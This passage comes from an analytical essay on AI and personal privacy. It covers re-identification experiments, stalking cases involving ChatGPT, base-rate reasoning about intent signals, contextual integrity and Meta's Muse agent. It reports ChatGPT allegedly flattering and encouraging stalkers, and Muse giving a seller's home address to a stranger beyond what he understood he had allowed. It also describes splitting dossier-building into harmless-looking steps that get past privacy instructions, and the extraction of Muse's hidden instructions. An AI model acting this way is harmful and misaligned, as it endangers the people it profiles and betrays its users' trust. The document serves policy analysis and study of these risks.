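
These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Standard rankings may also understate the risk from general-purpose models. *Where or Who?* (2026) shows that some specialised methods score well partly because they recognise the photographer, whose other pictures are in their reference collection. When the researchers removed those photographers' pictures, three methods' accuracy within one kilometre fell by 9% to 13%. Luo and colleagues largely avoided this problem by taking new pictures.

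### What people notice in their own words

People who know what their posts reveal can leave those details out. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people recognise what a comment reveals in *Beyond PII*. They showed 240 US adults short comments from a synthetic dataset, each of which let a model infer one of the eight traits used by Staab and colleagues. Participants recognised the revealed trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and worst on occupation, which only 21% recognised. In one comment, the writer said people respected "driving them around" more after a thirtieth birthday, and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver.

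Participants then learned which trait the comment revealed and tried to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer the trait. They succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT, given equally simple instructions, succeeded 50%. A tool designed to remove explicit personal information succeeded 24% of the time when it inserted placeholders and 12% when it substituted vaguer words, counting only the comments in which it found something to change.

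The most common mistake was rewording a comment without removing the clue. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", but the ghost story still pointed to Munich. One participant also changed the monarch to a man and removed the mention of ornate halls, which successfully hid the location.

The participants knew the study was about privacy, so they were probably more alert than people are when they post. But they might have tried harder if the comments had been about their own lives. Either way, an AI company can't assume that a woman who posted something accepted what a model could infer from it.

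### Filters that look for names and addresses

Many privacy tools search for explicit identifiers such as names, phone numbers and places. Wen and Li tested one on 143 of their interviews, chosen from those whose subject at least one model had identified. The tool altered 0.42% of the characters, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of the interviews. A job, a project and a period of years can together identify someone without any names. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing the models' average accuracy from 75% to 34%. However, several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

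More thorough rewriting can make people harder to identify from text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) presents a method that rewrites both revealing details and the context around them. It allowed the fewest identifications among the methods without a formal privacy guarantee, and it kept 72% to 76% of the text's usefulness. Losing about a quarter of the usefulness may be acceptable for a research dataset, but few people would rewrite every post that way.

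A filter that screened an AI assistant's answers for addresses and phone numbers would have the same weakness. It would block an answer that contained a street address but allow one saying that a woman probably drives a taxi, lives near a particular park and visits her parents every weekend, even though the second answer could be more useful to a stalker.

### Harmless steps in a harmful task

Instructing the model to protect privacy has worked in some experiments and failed in others. When Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%. Two combinations dropped to zero, but one model, Llama 4 Maverick, became slightly more accurate. Withholding the name didn't always protect the subject. Of the responses that withheld it, 37% came after the model had already retrieved the name during its search, and 58% still described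 the person in detail. One response left out a research fellow's name but gave the field, two institutions and an unusual job title, which would be enough for anyone to find the person.

Chen and colleagues added a similar instruction to their dossier system. Across four stages and four models, it blocked nothing in every combination but one, where GPT-4o stopped 7% of the time. They also tried placing text on the subject's pages to confuse the system, which worked in at most 0.23% of cases. The two teams used different models, but the form of the request probably matters more. Wen and Li openly asked for the identity of an anonymous person, whereas each stage of the dossier system asked for something routine, such as judging whether a passage was relevant or extracting facts from it.

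Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking deanonymization for the same reason, since their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking. A recruiter's software does all three to find candidates, and a shop's software does them to check whether two accounts belong to one customer. Wen and Li also cite Ko and colleagues (2026), who found that models can work out who someone is during an ordinary analysis that wasn't meant to identify anyone.

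Even a complete dossier can help the person it describes. Some of Chen's volunteers used theirs to ask websites to delete pages about them, and several pages were deleted. Blocking every step that could contribute to a dossier would therefore also block recruitment, fraud checks and people's attempts to protect themselves. The salesperson in E and the man in F could send an agent to the same pages and have it write the same summaries. Their requests differ in what each person ultimately wants to know and in anything they reveal about why they want to know it.

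## Recorded stalking cases and what a request reveals about intent

Three recent US court cases involving OpenAI's ChatGPT give some idea of what stalkers tell a chatbot about their reasons. One man went to prison, another is on probation after OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and a woman sued OpenAI over a third man's use of ChatGPT.

### The prosecution of Brett Dadig

In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster, with 14 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats. The indictment, summarized in *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2025), described 11 victims in several states. It alleged that Dadig turned up uninvited at women's homes and workplaces, followed them from work and posted their names and locations online.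 It also alleged that he violated protection orders obtained by two women, and that when gyms in one city banned him, he moved on to another.

He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, prosecutors announced in *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026). According to the Pittsburgh news site TribLive, the sentencing guidelines called for 41 to 51 months, and his lawyer told the court he had been severely mentally ill at the time. In October the judge sentenced him to nearly four years (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026).

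The indictment, quoted in Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, also describes Dadig's use of ChatGPT, which he called his "therapist" and "best friend". He asked what his future wife would be like and where she was. ChatGPT allegedly said he might meet her at a gym, and told him to keep messaging women and visit places where the "wife type" gathers. It also allegedly encouraged him to continue his podcast because the "haters" it attracted would bring in money.

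Dadig's guilty plea is good evidence of the stalking but much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. The indictment relies largely on his own account of the conversations, and Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* also presents the encouragement as Dadig's claim. Dadig, a podcaster, may well have exaggerated when he told his audience that ChatGPT was on his side.

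In the questions that prosecutors quoted, Dadig did not name a woman or ask for an address, so a filter that only checked for attempts to locate someone would not have flagged them. The gym bans and protection orders were serious warning signs, but it is unclear whether he mentioned them to ChatGPT. He had probably mentioned the backlash, since ChatGPT allegedly replied that people were "organizing around your name".

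### The threats that OpenAI reported to the FBI

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, was much more explicit. The fullest account, 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), is a Chinese article relaying USA Today's reporting. In March 2026 Zhou began writing to ChatGPT about a woman who had just left him after six months. He described her hobbies, the places she often went, his jealousy of other men and his hope of getting her back. He was soon writing about rape, murder and suicide.

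Zhou wrote, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month," according to Berrien in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. 박 (2026) adds in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that he planned to wait in the car park of a sports facility and to shoot her and then himself if she rejected him. Zhou also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none.

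OpenAI's reviewers can read conversations that its systems flag for possible plans to hurt others, and can go to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company reported Zhou to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. An officer who read them found rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Zhou had also kept contacting the woman, partly from phone numbers generated by apps, and she had saved many of the messages he sent her.

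Zhou was arrested that month and pleaded guilty in August. The charges were written death threats, aggravated stalking and the use of a communications device, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026). The court withheld a formal finding of guilt, so he has no felony conviction. It sentenced him to eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

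The file that reached the sheriff contained Zhou's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, so we don't know whether the assistant discouraged him, humoured him or helped. None of these reports describes him asking it to find the woman. He already knew where she went, as a former partner usually does. The case is the best evidence that a company can detect a dangerous user from his messages, although it also shows how slow the process can be. Asia Business Daily dates the threat to March. If that is right, Zhou's deadline for killing her had passed before the sheriff's office received the file.

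### A victim's lawsuit against OpenAI

In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend, who is unnamed, to harass her. According to NDTV's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Encouraged Stalker Ex-Boyfriend To Harass Her*, he turned to ChatGPT after the couple broke up in 2024, and it allegedly called her manipulative and unstable. He then allegedly used it to write clinical-style reports that falsely portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that he could not otherwise have produced such documents at that "volume and speed".

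According to the suit, OpenAI also had at least three warnings about him. Its safety system had blocked his account for "mass casualty weapons", not stalking, and an employee restored it, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. A few days after the woman sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such an order is temporary and does not decide whether her allegations are true.

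If the allegations are true, some of the clearest signals came from outside the conversation. A model asked to write up one man's view of his former girlfriend has only his side of the story. The company also had her warnings and could have connected them to his account.

### What the court cases miss

None of these accounts describes ChatGPT finding a woman's address or working out when she is alone. The men reportedly used it to get encouragement, rehearse a plan and produce damaging documents. The evidence that a chatbot can do what the man in request F wants therefore comes mostly from the experiments rather than the court cases.

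The recorded cases may also be a poor sample, because users who reveal little are less likely to appear in court papers. A man who asks for an address, gets it and says nothing more leaves few traces, and prosecutors can usually prove stalking without showing how he found the house. Zhou came to OpenAI's attention because he described a murder, and Dadig talked about ChatGPT on his own podcast.

There is little academic research on chatbots and violence against women and girls. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found 12 on the subject. Six of those were about a single companion app, Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier. The review distinguishes abuse that a chatbot starts, abuse that it helps a user commit, abuse that it acts out in role play, and replies that make abuse seem normal. Stalking falls mainly under the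 second category, which covers advice, tools and encouragement. The alleged replies to Dadig would also fit the fourth.

McGlynn and colleagues argue that help from a chatbot is markedly more dangerous than older kinds of technology-assisted abuse because it is so detailed and personal. That is plausible, but a dozen mostly old studies aren't enough to establish the comparison. Their explanation of why chatbots encourage such users is more persuasive. Companies train models partly on human approval, which favours agreeing with the user over challenging him. Someone who presents himself as the wronged party in a breakup is therefore likely to get sympathy, which is what the lawsuit alleges happened.

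### Candidate signals

The cases and the definition of stalking suggest six intent signals. Each also turns up in legitimate requests.

| Signal | In the recorded cases | A legitimate request that shares it |
|---|---|---|
| One named private person | The reports about the woman in the lawsuit | Serving court papers on a defendant |
| Her home or routine is the target | Zhou's notes on where his former girlfriend went | Delivering an inheritance to a lost relative |
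| Secrecy from her | Dadig's aliases | Planning a surprise party |
| Grievance or fixation | Zhou's jealousy and threats | Chasing a former flatmate for unpaid rent |
| Repeated requests | Zhou's two months of messages | A journalist's work on a long story |
| A recorded refusal of contact | The protection orders against Dadig | A survivor checking on the man her order names |

The first two concern what the requester wants to know, and the rest concern his reasons and his history with her. A stalker loses nothing by leaving out his reasons, such as his account of how she betrayed him, but he can't get her address without asking for it in some form. He can divide the job into innocent-looking steps, as the dossier experiment did, but then he has to know how to combine the results or have an agent that does.

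Many stalkers pursue a former partner, but whether an AI system should treat that relationship as a seventh signal also depends on how many ordinary requesters ask about a former partner. Many probably do, since separated couples have children, debts and leases to sort out.

Some stalkers have no history with the victim. *On social media, he saw a woman he’d never met* (Komando, 2026) describes two men arrested in August 2026 for allegedly pursuing women they had seen on social media. Police in Washington State said that most stalking follows a bad breakup but that the case there did not. Police in Illinois found the other man near a woman's garden at 2:39 a.m. and said he had researched her address. Neither case is known to involve a chatbot. A request from such a man might contain only a woman's name and a question about where she lives.

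### How much one signal says

Police were already investigating Zhou, who had made threats, when they found the signals in his messages. An AI system has to judge from such a signal whether the requester is a stalker, which is much harder because stalkers are probably a tiny share of the people who make such requests.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests for a private person's home address, and 10 come from stalkers. A signal such as a grievance against the subject appears in 60% of the stalkers' requests and 1% of the others.

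| Requests | From stalkers | From others | Share from stalkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| With the signal | 6 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Without the signal | 4 | 9,890 | 0.04% |

About 94% of the people who show the signal are harmless, even though it is 60 times as common among stalkers. The odds that a requester is a stalker start at 1 to 999. Observing the signal multiplies them by 60, the ratio of the two percentages, which gives 60 to 999, or about 1 to 17.

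A signal's rarity among harmless requesters matters more here than how many stalkers show it. If every stalker showed the signal instead of 60%, the share of harmful requests among those flagged would rise only from 5.7% to 9.1%. If the signal appeared in 0.1% of harmless requests instead of 1%, the share would rise to about 38%. A stated plan to kill someone is therefore a useful signal even though few stalkers will type one, because hardly anyone with an ordinary reason to find an address will.

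The starting odds matter just as much. People have many reasons to want an address, but few to want to know when a woman is home alone. If 5% of the people who asked that were stalkers, the same signal would raise the probability to 76%. The man's request in F is therefore probably more revealing than anything he says about his former colleague.

Several signals together can be strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose 6 stalkers and 100 harmless people show a first signal. If half of those stalkers and 2% of those harmless people also show a second signal, 3 stalkers and 2 others show both, so 60% of the requests with both signals are harmful. But signals often occur together for innocent reasons. For example, someone with a grievance against a former partner is also more likely to mention a court order. If half of the harmless people also showed the second signal, 3 stalkers and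 50 others would show both. The share of stalkers would still be 5.7%, so the second signal would add no information.

### Refusing when the requester is probably harmless

A 5.7% chance of harm can still justify a refusal. Let p be the probability that the requester is a stalker, H the harm of helping one, and C the cost of turning away someone harmless. Refusing does less damage on average when

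pH > (1 − p)C

which means that H has to be more than (1 − p)/p times as large as C. For requests with the signal, that ratio is about 17. For requests without it, the ratio is about 2,500.

Suppose that one in a hundred stalkers who get an address goes on to assault the woman, and that a harmless requester loses half an hour when refused. Refusing the requests with the signal would prevent one assault for about every 1,700 harmless people turned away, who would lose about 830 hours in total. Most people would accept that. Refusing the remaining requests would prevent one assault for about every 250,000 people turned away, who would lose around 124,000 hours. Many people would still accept it, but the case is less clear, and a company that refused this often would have a serious problem with over-refusal (declining legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones).

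Stalking also causes harm other than assault. According to the indictment, one of Dadig's victims moved out of her home, lost sleep and cut her working hours because she feared he would turn up. Stalkers who never touch their victims therefore add to H too.

One objection to refusing is that a stalker may be able to buy the address elsewhere. Komando puts the price on some people-search sites as low as 95 cents, in an article sponsored by a company that removes people's data from such sites. If nine out of ten refused stalkers bought the address, refusing would prevent only a tenth of the harm, and H would have to be about 170 times C, instead of 17, to justify refusing. This is a good objection to claims that a refusal will keep a woman safe. It is a weaker argument for helping, because most harmless requesters can use the same sites, so refusing harms them less too. The objection also applies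 mainly to addresses and relatives' names, which people-search sites sell. Finding out when a particular woman is usually alone takes work that many stalkers could not or would not do.

Reporting a user to the police needs much stronger evidence than refusing to answer. A harmless requester who is refused loses some time, while one who is reported could have police visit their home and keep their private messages on file. If 5.7% of users with the signal are stalkers, a company that reported all of them would report about 17 harmless people for each stalker. Human review helps, since a small team can read 106 conversations. Zhou's messages were also far more specific than a grievance, because they included a deadline, a place and a method.

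Because 94% of flagged requesters are harmless, a refusal that accuses the user of stalking will usually insult someone who has done nothing wrong. The assistant can decline to provide the address without speculating about why the user wants it, and still help with tasks that don't require the address, such as drafting the letter that a court officer will deliver.

### Why a clean request proves little

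In the example, four of the ten stalkers show no signal. The absence of a signal lowers the chance that a requester is a stalker from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500, but the assistant learns almost nothing from this because the requester was very probably harmless to begin with. An assistant that treated a polite, neutral request as safe would still give those four stalkers an address.

Once stalkers learn that mentioning a grievance leads to a refusal, they will stop doing it, while harmless people, who have no reason to be careful, will carry on. If only 20% of stalkers' requests then included a grievance, two of the roughly 102 flagged requests would be harmful and eight stalkers would get through. Asking the requester why he wants the address has a similar weakness. It may stop an impulsive stalker, but a careful one will learn from the question that he needs to invent a reason.

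A model that starts afresh with each conversation can't detect that the same person has asked about the same woman eleven times. The company may have the account's history, earlier warnings and complaints from the subject of the requests, as the lawsuit alleges OpenAI did. Using these records means keeping and searching private conversations, including those of people writing about abuse they have suffered. That loss of privacy is a reason to search for threats and repeated attempts to locate someone, rather than for every bitter remark about a former partner.

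### Survivors who are looking for an abuser

The hardest objection to using these signals is that a survivor of abuse may show all six. She asks about one named man, wants to know where he lives, and doesn't want him to find out that she asked. She is frightened and angry, she may check every few weeks, and there is a court order against contact. A system that counted signals would rate her as more dangerous than a calm man who asked for a woman's address with no explanation.

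Knowing whom the order protects would distinguish the two, but an assistant usually has only the requester's word for what the order says. Abusers also describe themselves as victims, and some may believe it. The man in the lawsuit allegedly circulated reports that described his former girlfriend as abusive and dangerous. A model that helped whoever sounded most afraid would sometimes help the wrong person, and it might be especially likely to make this mistake if it had helped write that person's story.

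Survivors also affect the calculation, because refusing one can do far more harm than wasting half an hour of her time. Suppose that 30 of the 100 harmless people with the signal are survivors. Refusing everyone with the signal would stop six stalkers and turn away 30 survivors, or five for each stalker. Even ignoring the other harmless requesters, this is worthwhile only if the average harm to a refused survivor is less than a fifth of the harm from helping a stalker. The harm might not be that small if she needs the address to avoid moving onto the same street as the man who harmed her.

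The usual answer to a survivor who asks about the man who stalked her is to send her to the police or the courts, which can often do things an assistant can't, such as serving him with papers without telling her where he lives. But the woman in Washington had documented the harassment and obtained a protection order, and the man allegedly violated it. Dadig violated two women's protection orders. A survivor whose order has been violated has good reason to want information of her own.

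Much of the help a stalking survivor needs is of little use to an abuser. An assistant can help her find out what a search reveals about her, remove her address from people-search sites, record incidents, apply for a protection order and plan a safe route to work. It can do this without deciding whether she is telling the truth, because an abuser posing as a survivor would gain little from learning how to hide his own address.

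She still wants to know where the man is now. An assistant could give a narrower answer, such as whether public records place him in the town where she lives. A yes or no gives at most one bit of information on average, while an address gives a dozen or more. But an abuser looking for a woman who has fled could ask about one town after another, and learning the right town may be most of what he needs. Even the narrow answer is safe only if the system limits how many places one account can check, and a determined man can get around that limit by opening more accounts.

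When an assistant can't tell whether a request comes from a survivor or an abuser, the better default is probably to withhold the other person's address and routine but still give the safety help. Telling an abuser where a woman has fled can be fatal and can't be undone, whereas a survivor who is refused can still turn to a victims' advocate, who can meet her and check her account. This default leaves some survivors worse off, particularly those whom the police have already failed. It is easier to defend if the assistant explains plainly what it won't look up and puts real effort into the safety help.

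## Context and consent: arguments and surveys

A survivor and an abuser may ask for an address in the same words, so a system that judges only the requester's purpose will sometimes misjudge it. Many privacy theorists start instead with who would receive the information and on what terms. For example, a woman's doctor, landlord and sister may all know where she lives without wronging her.

### Five facts about a flow of information

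The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In her view, every social setting, such as medicine, work or friendship, has norms about how information should move, and sharing information violates privacy only when it breaks those norms. A patient loses no privacy by telling her doctor that she is pregnant, but a receptionist who tells her employer violates her privacy.

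Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms of transmission, such as confidence, sale, consent or a court order. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Here are the parameters for scoring accounts to choose an email offer (request B) and for finding out where a former colleague lives and when she is alone (request F).

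| Parameter | Request B | Request F |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The customer, by shopping | The woman's own posts, other people's posts, perhaps a data broker |
| Recipient | The shop's marketing team | A man she used to work with |
| Subject | The customer | The woman |
| Type | Purchases, clicks and a predicted response | Her address and the hours when she is alone |
| Terms | The shop uses its records to sell her things | Each source learned or shared its part for a different reason |

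B passes fairly easily, because most customers expect a shop to remember what they bought, and the score stays inside the company. It would fail if the shop sold the score to an insurer. The pregnancy predictions in C are more doubtful, even though they start with the same marketing team. If the shop uses them to mail coupons to a household, whoever opens the envelope also becomes a recipient of the prediction.

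F would give information to the wrong recipient and break the terms on which it was shared. Colleagues share phone numbers and calendars to get work done, and that doesn't entitle a man who has left the company to know about her evenings. This is true even though anyone can open some of the pages, because she posted the photograph of a café for her friends.

F also exposes a difficulty in applying the theory. The system inferred that she is alone on Tuesdays from details that several people shared separately. Each of those flows might be acceptable, but nobody shared the inferred fact itself. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by separating three decisions: whether to draw an inference, whether to keep it and whether to pass it on. An assistant that answers F draws the inference and passes it on in one step. It should therefore apply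 the five parameters to the answer it is about to give, with the requester as the recipient, as well as to the pages it read.

### How harmless facts can add up to harm

Solove reaches a similar conclusion about F without relying on the norms of any setting. People depend on facts about them being scattered. A woman can let her gym, her employer and her neighbours each know part of her week because hardly anyone will bother to put the parts together. Someone who compiles the parts removes that protection, even if none of them was secret.

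Solove is concerned about what compiled facts reveal about a person and about the power they give whoever holds them over her. The facts can also mislead, because they lose the explanations that went with them when they are taken from different settings, and others may then base decisions about her on a distorted picture.

A fact that is harmless on its own can do damage when added to fifty other harmless facts. In the city example, one more ordinary trait could be enough to narrow a handful of people to one. The danger depends on what the requester can do with the whole set. An address and two regular appointments help someone wait outside a woman's house, but a list of 200 publications doesn't. An assistant can therefore look at what the finished answer makes possible without setting a maximum number of facts.

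In the dossier experiment, doctoral students found far fewer facts than a program did in a similar time, so the effort of compiling had been protecting people. This answers the sceptic, who could also say that compiling public facts adds nothing because anyone could have done it. But the result also weakens Solove's case from now on. Compiling now takes so little effort that facts are hardly scattered any more, and a refusal by one assistant restores little of the old protection. Still, people seem to share his intuition, since participants in that study rated compiled information as the most invasive kind.

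### Bad norms, new norms and missing context

Contextual integrity relies on norms, and some norms are bad. In some communities people think a husband is entitled to know where his wife is, so a neighbour who reports her movements to him is following the local norm. Norms of discretion have also protected violent men when friends and police treated what happened at home as a private matter.

Nissenbaum answers that we should presume an established norm is right, but that a critic can overturn it by showing that a different flow of information would better serve the people affected, wider values such as freedom and fairness, and the purposes of the setting. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that the hardest cases still depend on ordinary moral argument, in which an AI company's designers may disagree with each other and with their users.

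Other norms are unsettled. Chen's participants disagreed sharply about whether a stranger may profile someone from public data, so an assistant can't look up the rule. Nissenbaum suggests borrowing norms from the most similar established practice. For an AI agent that keeps notes on its user's friends, the closest match might be a secretary with a good address book, which few people would object to, or a private detective who files hourly reports.

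A practice can also change the norms that people use to judge it. If a flow is acceptable whenever people expect it, a company can make almost anything acceptable by doing it for long enough. Findings by Monteiro and colleagues make this worry more plausible. Their participants rated their comfort with inferences about themselves from 1 to 5. Inferences that seemed intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74, while intrusive but unsurprising ones averaged 3.17. The two groups contained only 35 inferences in total, and the inferences in each group were different, so the comparison doesn't show that getting used to something makes people comfortable with it. But if it does, later surveys will record growing acceptance of a practice that is as harmful as ever. A stalker who knows a woman's routine, for example, is just as dangerous in a society where everyone has a dossier. This is a good reason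 to judge a flow by its effects as well as by what people expect.

A model rarely has the whole context. The request usually shows what type of information the requester wants and about whom, but the model has only his word for the rest. It can still consider which missing facts would make the request acceptable and how likely they are. In E, almost any ordinary background would make the salesperson's request for a summary of a business contact acceptable. In F, even a close friendship wouldn't explain why the requester needs to know when she is alone, and a friend with a good reason could ask her. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which models applied the theory poorly without guidance, but did better when told to reason through the parameters one by one. That helps with judgement, but it can't reveal what the requester has left out or made up.

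### What the subject's consent can settle

Consent is one of the conditions under which information can be shared, and it seems to offer a way around these disputes. A customer who joins a loyalty scheme and asks for recommendations knows that the shop is profiling her, gets something in return and can leave. Someone profiled covertly has no such knowledge, benefit or choice. Consent also explains why it was acceptable for Chen's team to compile dossiers on volunteers, who could then read what the system had found.

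But a click on "I agree" is weak evidence that someone knew what she was agreeing to. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join an invented social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed clauses that shared their data with employers and took their first-born child as payment. When a requester tells an assistant that "all our customers consented", the customers may have clicked "I agree" without understanding the terms.

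Companies can also avoid asking for consent. In July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let people put any adult with a public Instagram account into a generated picture. Meta didn't notify the people pictured, and anyone who objected had to opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The opt-out could help only people who knew about the feature. A CNET reporter took less than a minute to put a colleague's face on a pirate, and the colleague didn't know until someone told her, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*. Meta withdrew the feature after the criticism.

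One person's consent can expose information about other people. Data from women on Target's baby-shower registry let the store predict other women's pregnancies. Sharing a phone's contact list exposes others more directly, because it gives an app the names and numbers of people who may not use it. Scientific American's *Social Media Sites Can Profile Your Contacts* explains that companies can build "shadow profiles" of these people. An advocacy group based in Ireland was already making accusations against Facebook over this issue in 2011.

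In other cases, requiring consent would defeat a legitimate purpose. A minister who has taken bribes won't agree to a journalist's profile of him, and a defendant avoiding a process server won't agree to be found. The justification must then come from the subject's public role or a court's authority, and both are limited. For example, a journalist who may examine a minister's property purchases has no need to know when the minister's daughter walks home from school.

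Finally, an assistant usually can't verify a claim of consent, since anyone can type "She said it was fine". A requester can also claim to be the subject, paste in a woman's posts and ask what a stranger could learn about "me". Many people who worry about being stalked should ask this question, so refusing everyone would be a mistake. A partial solution is to withhold details that the real subject already knows. The woman herself knows where she lives, so the assistant can tell her that some of her posts give away her neighbourhood, or that people-search sites list her address, and help her remove both without printing the address or working out her timetable. An impostor would still learn something, but much less than he wanted.

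### Muse and the people its users know

Meta's Muse agent raises the problem of other people's consent on a large scale. Muse, which Meta released in the United States in September 2026, can read a user's email, fill in forms, negotiate and book travel. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. Muse can do this only by keeping health or religious information about people who may never have heard of it, even though the task seems harmless and even considerate.

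In October, TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported that Muse's instructions call for much more. Every hour, Muse updates its pages on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages cover how the user and each contact met, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Some pages are about people who don't use Muse. TIME reported that Muse has 4 million users, so far more people than that could have a page.

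WIRED published similar findings from instructions that Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, had extracted. The instructions called for a "page for every person in the user's life" (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*). Each page has headings for facts, history, the relationship, things in common, "Open Threads" and "Strengthening" (summarised in Tech Times UK, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life*). Muse might record where a contact lives, a planned move, a birthday or a quarrel with the user that has since been resolved, along with how close the two are and what the relationship seems to need. Under "Strengthening", it suggests ways to bring them closer, such as topics of conversation. The instructions also require Muse to use only the evidence it has, and treat an invented detail as worse than a blank page.

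These instructions are good evidence of what Meta designed Muse to do, but weaker evidence of what a typical page contains, since someone who connects only a calendar gives Muse little to write down.

Meta didn't dispute the findings. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that users control how much access it has and can tell it to forget things. Meta also said it doesn't share the data with its advertising system or other people's agents, but it does use lessons from individual agents, with identifying details removed, to improve the product. Users can open and read the files, which is more openness than most companies offer.

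Only the user has these controls. A friend who confides in an email hasn't chosen to share anything with Muse, and the user may have chosen only to connect an inbox that holds ten years of other people's messages. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that non-users have no way to opt out. The user's own control is also limited, because telling Muse to forget something may leave the original message in the chat. TIME found an instruction not to mention this.

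A person can agree to use an agent without agreeing to everything it does. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that, within days of its launch, Muse negotiated a sale for a man on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer his home address and arranged a pickup without his realising that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones he had already given. Sataua (2026) points out in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that the incident raises questions about how much access agents should have. The incident also suggests that permissions should name a recipient. A seller may be happy for his agent to know his address and for a confirmed buyer to learn it at the last moment, but he would want to decide when to share it.

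### Whose consent should count

There is a good case for treating the user's consent as enough. People have long kept diaries and address books, and they don't ask a friend's permission to write down her nut allergy. If every contact had to agree first, an agent couldn't read an ordinary email. The page also draws mostly on what the user already knows or could find in his own inbox, so it doesn't obviously reveal the friend's secrets to anyone new.

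*Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by a lawyer at the US campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), is much more suspicious of Meta's motives. It also warns that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest. The user's friends have even less reason to expect such a duty toward them.

Solove's argument explains why the diary comparison is limited. A man may once have read that his girlfriend goes climbing on Thursdays, that her flatmate is away in March and that she has changed gyms. He has probably forgotten most of it, which protects her. An agent that compiles the messages every hour keeps these details, and it may infer things that neither of them wrote. According to Tech Times UK, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told WIRED that such inferences are concerning whether or not they are correct.

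If she then leaves him, his agent still has her page, and an instruction to strengthen relationships could lead it to suggest a reason to get back in touch. None of the reports describes this, but most stalkers pursue someone they know, so designers should plan for it. His consent to the page shouldn't count for much in that case.

The user's consent seems enough when a contact gave him the information herself and would expect him to use it that way, such as planning a menu around her allergy. It doesn't seem enough for working out her routine, guessing at her health or giving her address to someone else. If she has asked him to leave her alone, her request should outweigh any permission he gives about her. An agent that reads his email, unlike an ordinary chatbot, could often find such a request there.

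Giving contacts their own opt-out is difficult. To honour a request from a woman who doesn't use Muse, Meta would have to search other people's private files and work out which mentions of "Anna" refer to her. That would mean linking pages about her that are now separate, which would create a fuller dossier on her before deleting it. Meta also plans an encrypted version that even the company can't read, which would stop it from reading about contacts but also from finding the pages they want deleted. A more workable approach would be to limit what each agent records and keeps, for example by leaving out contacts' movements and deleting pages on people the user no longer hears from.

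### What people accept when researchers ask them

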